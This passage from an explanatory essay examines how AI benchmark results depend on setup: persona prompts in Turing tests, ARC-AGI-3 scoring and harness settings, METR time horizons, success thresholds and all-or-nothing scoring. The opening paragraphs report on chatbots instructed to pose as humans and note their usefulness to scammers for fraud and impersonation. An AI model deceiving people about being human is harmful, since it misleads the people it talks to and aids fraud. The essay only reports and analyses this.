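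Jones and Bergen also defend the persona prompt, arguing that every program needs instructions and that a model without any would fail trivially by admitting that it is an AI. They accept that the drop in performance without a persona matters, because it suggests the models could not easily work out for themselves how to seem human. Bergen makes the same point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models".

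That makes the result most relevant to fraud and impersonation, where the choice of line matters less. A scammer holding thousands of conversations could profit from a chatbot that fools a third of people, or far fewer, so the chatbot doesn't have to be as convincing as a real person. Unlike the interrogators, strangers online usually aren't looking out for a machine. A bank that wants to know whether its staff can spot an impostor would learn more from how often they are fooled in conversations like the ones they normally have than from whether the chatbot passed.

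## How test software and settings change the score

Some models passed the Turing test with a persona prompt and failed it without one. The harness, the software around the model, can matter just as much. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same puzzle games. People who see a headline score seldom learn which harness the testers used. That month, the heads of two technology companies said artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually described as AI that equals human intelligence, had arrived or was arriving.

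### The games and the scoring formula

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out by experiment what the keys do and how to win. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that players couldn't rely on cultural knowledge. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition.

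The score rewards players who need few moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* calls it relative human action efficiency. If *h* is the human baseline for a level, in moves, and *a* is the number of moves the player took, then

level score = min( 1.15, (*h* / *a*)² )

An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. Level 5 has five times the weight of level 1 in a game's score, and the game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Here is an invented game:

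| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Player's moves | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.15 (capped) |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1.15 + 2.00 + 1.92 + 1.00 = 6.07, and the weights add up to 15, so the player scores 40%. Without the squaring the score would be 50%, and a plain count of completed levels would give 80%. The foundation squares the ratio because it thought half credit was too generous for a player who needs twice as many moves as a person. It also stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level, since by then the model can earn at most 4% for that level.

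The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32. The scoring documentation and *VISTA* (2026), a paper by other researchers who used the official scorer, apply the cap after squaring.

### Who counts in the human baseline

ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt and no instructions. They earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished.

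The baseline was originally the second-best of the ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. Soon after launch, in April 2026, the foundation replaced this with the median move count among the players who completed the level, taking the slower of the two middle players when their number is even. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a baseline set by one very good run partly measured luck, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the lowest move count out of reach. The foundation also raised the cap on a level score from 1.00 to 1.15, so that a player who does very well on most levels can make up for a poor one.

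ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, but models were then scoring below 1%. The choice of baseline can matter far more on a level that a model completes. Suppose four of ten testers complete a level, in 30, 40, 50 and 90 moves, and a model completes it in 60. The model scores (40/60)², or 44%, if the baseline is the second-best tester, and (45/60)², or 56%, if it is the median of the testers who completed the level. Both scores make the model look worse than a human, but it did better than seven of the ten testers, since six never completed the level and one took 90 moves.

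The six players who didn't finish have no move count, so the baseline leaves them out. Its median therefore describes the typical person who succeeded rather than the typical person who tried. Only two of twelve players finished the last level of the game sp80, so the median there is the second-best result of the twelve.

ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported that "Humans score 100%" and that frontier AI scored 0.26%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 100% means that each game was finished by at least two people, which is true by design because the foundation rejected or reworked any game that wasn't. The 0.26% is a score under the formula. OpenAI later used the published gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games under the same formula.

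The 48% and the 100% are compatible. In the foundation's data, people finished a public game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In the other attempts, they scored zero on the levels they didn't complete, which usually carry the most weight. Many of those who did finish lost credit for using more moves than the baseline. A forum commenter, momom2, compared the method to p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result, and complained that the method guarantees high human scores. That complaint is fair about the slogan but not about the formula, which gave the average tester less than half marks. If the launch post had used 48%, people would still have been far ahead of the models.

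### OpenAI's two settings

For the first few months, most observers blamed the models for their low scores. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records and traced the failures to faulty reasoning. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level despite misunderstanding what a click did, then got stuck on the second. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called the result "scandalous" in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

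Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI examined Sol's attempts and gave a different explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also kept only the latest 175,000 characters of the conversation. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell at most 42 screens fit. A single late level can take a person 50 moves, and by then the harness would have cut the level's first screens from the conversation.

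Bigio and Sanders changed both settings. They kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of a conversation when the conversation grows too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still below the estimated 48% for the average tester. Sol also wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

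OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result and ran the test itself. But it compared the same model on the same games, and ARC Prize later found a large effect of the same two features in its own tests of a newer model. Chollet also largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings available to every customer acceptable. The experiment doesn't prove that the spring diagnosis of GPT-5.5 was wrong, but a model that forgets its reasoning after every move could easily complete a level without learning the game, which is one of the faults ARC Prize had described.

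### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games in two ways. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter uses the context features that the model's maker designed, which for Astra meant preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

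| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the provider adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but only about three in the adapter. The bottom row also suggests that preserved reasoning can't explain the whole difference between the harnesses. With reasoning off, there was presumably little or none to preserve, so most of the 61.5-point gap in that row probably comes from how the two harnesses handle the game's history. ARC Prize didn't test preserved reasoning and history handling separately.

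Chance can't explain gaps of this size. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize uses single runs and doesn't average them, so each figure has some noise. By the standard error formula in the first section, a score of 62.7% on 55 games has a standard error of at most √(0.627 × 0.373 / 55), or 6.5 points. That is too large to tell whether maximum effort is really better than extra high, but much smaller than the 36-point gap between the harnesses at maximum effort. The policy also limits a run to $10,000. Enforcing that limit would have stopped every Astra run early, since the standard runs cost between $26,098 and $49,791 each and the adapter runs between $17,332 and $23,457.

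At maximum effort in the provider adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had matched and surpassed human parity on its measure of action efficiency. ARC Prize's summary understates the result by saying that Astra beat the "median tested human", because the baseline is the median of only those who completed each level, which is harder to beat.

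Whether Astra's standard-harness score passes depends on which human result is the threshold. Its 62.7% was well below the 100% it would have earned by matching the typical successful player on every level, but above the 48% OpenAI estimated for the average tester. The second comparison is rough because the 48% comes from the public games. ARC Prize's paper says the private games are harder than the public ones, but its testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

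Other companies' models soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, all in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a provider adapter for its perfect score. The list gives only one figure per model, which for GPT-6 is 99.95%, so it omits the 62.7%.

### The case for each harness

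ARC Prize argues for testing every model with the same minimal harness, with the same prompt, the same interface and no added tools, because differences in scores are then more likely to come from the models. The foundation also wants to measure the system's intelligence, not that of the engineers who prepared it. As an extreme example of the problem, it demonstrated a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

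A less extreme case came from Duke University, where researchers built a harness while working on three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0.0% on another game with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that gains from a specially engineered harness don't carry over to unfamiliar games. Its human testers also had no preparation or tools, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under its minimal conditions.

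OpenAI argues that the minimal harness measures a product nobody uses. ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, keep the model's reasoning and compact long conversations, and OpenAI trains its models to work that way. Any developer can switch on the same settings. Removing them for every model isn't neutral, because it most disadvantages the models that rely on them. It also led people to mistake a memory problem for poor reasoning.

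The Duke result is a good argument against harnesses tuned to particular games, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's settings, which contain nothing about the games and raised scores on games the company had not seen. The comparison with human testers also supports OpenAI's settings, because the testers had no code or scratch pads but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

ARC Prize's best argument is that outsiders can't tell from an adapter score how much of a lead comes from the model and how much from its maker's software. The foundation can't inspect the preserved reasoning, and each company's adapter works differently. Chollet called this "a potential parity issue", which he would accept if testers report settings and costs clearly. The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. The foundation's paper notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique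 outsiders wrapped around a model, and that OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. The foundation expects the best harness ideas to be built into models too.

The adapter score is more useful for choosing a model to use through its maker's software, while the standard score is better for comparing models under identical conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both.

### 99.9% against 7.8%

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, created a problem by putting results from the two harnesses in the same row of a table. The row gave ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's harness with the two changed settings, which it said didn't specifically target the benchmark. The scores for Sol and Opus 5 came from the standard harness.

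| Semi-private games | Standard harness | Preserved reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The launch post compared opposite corners of this table, so the 92-point gap combines the effects of a better model and a better harness. With the standard harness, the improvement is 55 points, which is still very large. The July experiment can't complete the right-hand column because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games. Five weeks before the launch post, OpenAI had argued that the standard harness badly understated Sol's ability, but it then used Sol's score from that harness as the baseline for its new model.

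The comparison spread widely. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that the site's launch coverage had repeated it without the caveat. The Decoder had made a similar mistake in July, when it reported that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%. Those scores came from different harnesses and different sets of games. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the choice of games probably raised its score as well.

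### The "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a briefing on the release that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this model". Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, then wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

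Brockman publicised the ARC-AGI-3 result, but he also stressed Astra's skill at operating a computer, so replacing 99.9% with 62.7% doesn't refute him. The higher score wouldn't have proved him right either, because he gave no threshold for judging any result.

ARC Prize was much more cautious. It said at the benchmark's launch that scores near the maximum would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and in September it repeated that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It called the games tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals that the real world often lacks. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

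This position is consistent, since a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But the foundation was less careful about low scores in April, when it published its human data and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A low score is good evidence that a system lacks an ability only if the harness isn't limiting the system's performance, and Astra's results show how much a harness can limit it.

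### Rival thresholds for AGI

People who state a threshold choose very different ones. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" suggests a majority, but the charter doesn't specify whether to count tasks, jobs or wages. On one reading, OpenAI's models had met this threshold by December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Thinking won 61% of its GDPval comparisons with professionals, excluding ties. On a stricter reading they hadn't, because GDPval's tasks are fully specified and so provide little evidence of autonomy. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, asks why economic value should define general intelligence at all, since what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and institutions.

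Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. A system could do most paid work better than people and still fall short of this definition by failing at something ordinary. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, expects Astra to fall short in this way. He told Information Age that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't, but he gave no example.

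ARC Prize sets a higher bar, the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". One skill that people can learn and a system can't would show that the system falls short, but no finite set of games could show that it qualifies. The definition also depends on what "efficiently" means. The foundation counts moves, and by that measure Astra was about twice as efficient as its human baseline. By cost it was far less efficient, since its best run works out at about $340 per game, while the testers' session fees came to about $13 per game they attempted.

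The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a test that tolerates some failures. They listed ten very different tasks and would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Someone else might have chosen seven or nine, but the threshold is fixed in advance, so anyone can check the result against it.

The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's former contract with Microsoft treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, at which point Microsoft would lose access to the newest technology. A profit threshold is easier to verify than "most economically valuable work", which may be why the companies chose it with billions of dollars at stake. But profit depends on prices, competitors and computing costs as well as ability, so a modest system with a near-monopoly could meet the threshold when a far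 more capable one given away for free would not.

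## How often a system must succeed to count as able

OpenAI's charter and Shane Legg's definition of minimal AGI describe the work a system must be able to do, but not how often it must succeed. The question rarely comes up for people, because someone who can do a task today can usually do it tomorrow. But an AI system may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a claim that it "can" do something needs a success threshold, the share of attempts that must succeed. In one set of 2025 results, the same model could handle two hours of work at one success threshold and less than four minutes at another.

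### How METR measures a time horizon

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) publishes the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after finding that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

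METR starts with a collection of tasks. The suite it used in early 2026 had about 230, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each is self-contained and has a goal that a program can check.

METR then finds out how long each task takes people. It hires contractors with an average of about five years' experience, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. If several succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people who take one hour and four hours, that is √(1 × 4), or two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. If there is no successful attempt, a researcher usually estimates the time.

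Next, each model attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a curve that relates the success rate to the length of the task. If *t* is the human time, the predicted success rate is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *h* and β are numbers that a program chooses separately for each model, so that the curve matches the results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for time, the curve is a backward S that runs from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones.

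### What a stricter success threshold does

Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success threshold *p*:

*t<sub>p</sub>* = *h* × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)<sup>1/β</sup>

The ratio between the horizons at two thresholds *p* and *q* is therefore

*t<sub>p</sub>* / *t<sub>q</sub>* = ( (1 − *p*)*q* / (*p*(1 − *q*)) )<sup>1/β</sup>

Because *h* cancels, the proportion by which a stricter threshold shortens the horizon depends only on β, the steepness of the curve. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% multiplies the horizon by (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>, and raising it from 50% to 95% multiplies it by (1/19)<sup>1/β</sup>.

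OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. A forum post, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. The ratio is 25 / 137, or 0.182, which makes 1/β about 1.23. The rest of the curve follows:

| Success threshold | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
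| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 3.7 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |

METR published only the rows for 50% and 80%. Using the same curve, a writer could impress readers by reporting that GPT-5 sometimes completed tasks that take a person a day and a half, or reassure them by reporting that it was unreliable on anything longer than a few minutes.

The lower rows are also the least trustworthy, because the curve may not hold that far. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. If GPT-5 succeeded on 80% of 25-minute tasks, it probably did little better on four-minute tasks, and its true 95% horizon could be under two minutes.

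### The newest figures and how uncertain they are

In March 2026 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 50% horizon was about five times GPT-5's, but the 80% horizon was less than three times GPT-5's. Part of that difference may come from the method, since METR used a larger set of tasks for Opus 4.6 and thinks its curve understates the 80% horizons of recent models.

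METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The headline leaves out the success threshold. If the figure is a 50% horizon of 40 hours and success falls as gradually with task length as it does for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be about four hours.

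Any such number has wide error bars, historically about a factor of two in each direction and wider for the strongest models, according to a METR note by one of the researchers behind the method. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The task suite had few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so it contained little that the best models reliably failed. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

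The analysis matters as well as the tasks. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program contained a penalty on steep curves, which METR later called a mistake. A strong model has attempted mostly tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through those results crosses 50% further to the right. Removing the penalty cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. METR then tried other reasonable changes, starting from the corrected figure:

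| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| With the mistaken penalty | about 14.5 hours |
| Corrected | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |

The last row is the strangest, because a model with strictly better results gets a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. With the failures removed, the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours. The fourth row differs from the second mainly because of a few public machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

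The growth rate is much more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change the doubling time. METR also finds very similar trends at the 50% and 80% success thresholds, so the trend is less sensitive to the threshold than the share of pupils above a cut score is. The doubling time would also be wrong, however, if METR's contractors were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

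### What a time horizon does not mean

A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work unsupervised for that long. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they write much of the code in one go and look up fewer things.

Others take the horizon to be the longest task a model can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* begins by describing it that way, although its own account of the method gives the 50% definition. Models complete some tasks much longer than their horizon and fail others much shorter than it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A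 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance on each task, and trying again won't help with the third that GPT-5 always fails.

A third mistake is to treat a doubling in task length as a doubling in ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told its audience that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. That figure refers to the length of the tasks, which is measured in human working time and so describes the tasks rather than the system. Fithian's analysis suggests that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Benchmark scores have no natural unit, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the same is true of every scale of AI ability, so nobody can say what "twice as good" would mean.

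The horizon also applies to a particular kind of task, with clear instructions and a checkable answer. METR compares models with people who had no previous knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. When METR applied the same method to tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The November update included tasks that require judgement, and the models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

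Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the time horizons Naam projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived these projections from scores on Epoch AI's general index rather than from METR's measurements, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even with a large allowance for both problems, the choice of tasks would matter about as much as raising the success threshold, which divided GPT-5's horizon by five and Opus 4.6's by ten.

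### Why 50%, and what could replace it

METR has good statistical reasons for using 50%. The success rate changes fastest with task length in the middle of the curve, so an error in the measured rate does the least damage there. In the formula above, a small change in the logarithm of *t* changes *p* by β*p*(1 − *p*) times as much. Dividing the standard error of a success rate on *n* tasks, √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), by that factor gives the standard error of the logarithm of the horizon:

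1 / ( β √( *n p*(1 − *p*) ) )

The number of tasks needed for a given precision is therefore proportional to 1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)). This expression equals 4 at 50%, 6.25 at 80%, 21 at 95% and 101 at 99%, so a 99% horizon takes about 25 times as many tasks as a 50% one. METR estimates that it would need around 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If two in 100 were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

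These reasons for measuring at 50% don't show that a 50% success rate is good enough for any particular use. The METR note says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. When a failure wastes only the time it takes to notice it, a much lower rate can be worthwhile. GDPval estimates that a model saves an expert time once its work is good enough in about 27% of cases.

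The threshold could instead be human reliability, so that a system counts as able to do tasks of a given length when it succeeds as often as qualified people do. The threshold would then vary with the task. METR's analysis cites research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, which would put the threshold for a one-minute task at 99% or higher. Skilled people fail day-long programming tasks much more often, so requiring 99% on those tasks would hold a system to a higher standard than skilled people meet.

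That is fairer than a fixed percentage, but METR's data can't yet supply the human figure. Its contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and METR ignores failed attempts when it calculates human times. ErnestScribbler estimates that including them would lengthen the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than six hours.

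### One success in four tries, or four in four

Researchers also measure reliability by running the same task several times. If a system succeeds on a share *p* of tries and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Papers write these measures as pass@*k* and pass<sup>*k*</sup>, which look confusingly similar. With four tries they give very different pictures:

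| Success per try | At least one of four succeeds | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 97% | almost 100% | 89% |

The middle column is relevant when somebody can easily check the answers. A programmer with good automatic tests can run a model four times and keep whichever program passes. The right-hand column matters more when nobody checks, as with a system that reads thousands of invoices overnight.

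Tries are rarely independent, and the formulas mislead when failures cluster. A system that always fails the same 3% of questions and always gets the others right scores 97% on a single try, 97% for at least one success in four tries, and 97% for four successes in four. Its users could learn which questions not to give it, which they could not do if it failed 3% of the time at random.

Kelly and colleagues at Google designed Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026, to measure consistency on easy questions. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising. The exam has 136 families of prompts, each made up of a seed prompt and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. Under their strictest measure, a model gets credit only for families it solves consistently across repeated runs and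 variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and reached 100% on the lenient measure, which requires only one success in four. They averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures was 80 percentage points. The leading models could solve every family at least some of the time, so their problem was inconsistency more than a lack of ability. Pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped less with pictures than with text.

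The researchers chose questions in a way that lowers the scores. They kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd to a person, a criterion they call "shock value". This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but models would do better on easy questions picked at random.

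Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best strict score, 92.4%, and that "Even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time." That 8% is the share of families on which the model was not fully consistent. On a single try, the top five models failed 2% to 4% of the time, even though the questions were selected because models get them wrong. Readers who took the 8% as an error rate would overestimate how often the model fails by a factor of two to four.

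### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden jumps

The rule for succeeding on every try also describes a single task with several steps, if one wrong step spoils the result. A system that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, of the time. Here is how the two scores compare for a series of improving models:

| Success on each step | Success on all ten steps |
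|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An evaluator who grades every step sees steady progress down the table, while one who grades only finished tasks sees three models that almost always fail, followed by four that improve very quickly. The second model would probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, even though it gets more than half of the steps right.

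A falling error rate can look like rapid growth in task length. A system that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles that length to about 138 steps. Real tasks are less simple than this. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, the 50% horizon would be about three times as long as the 80% horizon, but GPT-5's was more than five times as long.

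Researchers have long disputed whether jumps in test scores come from the models or from the scoring. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on arithmetic such as three-digit addition until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then improved sharply. If abilities do appear this way, tests on today's models give little warning of what the next ones will do.

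Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. They examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct multiple-choice option. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many changes it would take to correct each answer, the jump became a gradual improvement. With a larger set of questions, even the small models' exact-match scores were above chance. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

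Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They warned in 2022 that exact matching can hide gradual gains on long answers, but pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. In a 2023 reply, Wei added that for many tasks, people care about getting exactly the right answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer like 37 is no use to them.

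A later study by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), partly supports Wei's position. It compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, then rose, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. Harsh scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

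The two sides disagree more about whether anyone could have predicted the scores than about what the scores show. Partial credit helps evaluators anticipate success on a whole task only if they know in advance which partial measure will lead to it. For addition, they can count correct digits. For a network attack, they could grade each stage separately, but a model that does well on every stage in isolation may still fail to connect them. If an attack has ten independent stages and evaluators report only completed attacks, a model that succeeds at each stage 70% of the time would score 3%, and a successor that succeeds 90% of the time would score 35%.

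## How results turn into headlines

Papers and launch posts usually report at least some of the choices that shape a score, such as the harness, the success threshold and the people used for comparison. A headline rarely has room for them, and the result may already have been shortened in an announcement and again in a news story.

### From the paper to the headline

In June 2026 several news sites covered Jones and Bergen's Turing test experiments, whose results depended heavily on the persona prompt and on who asked the questions.

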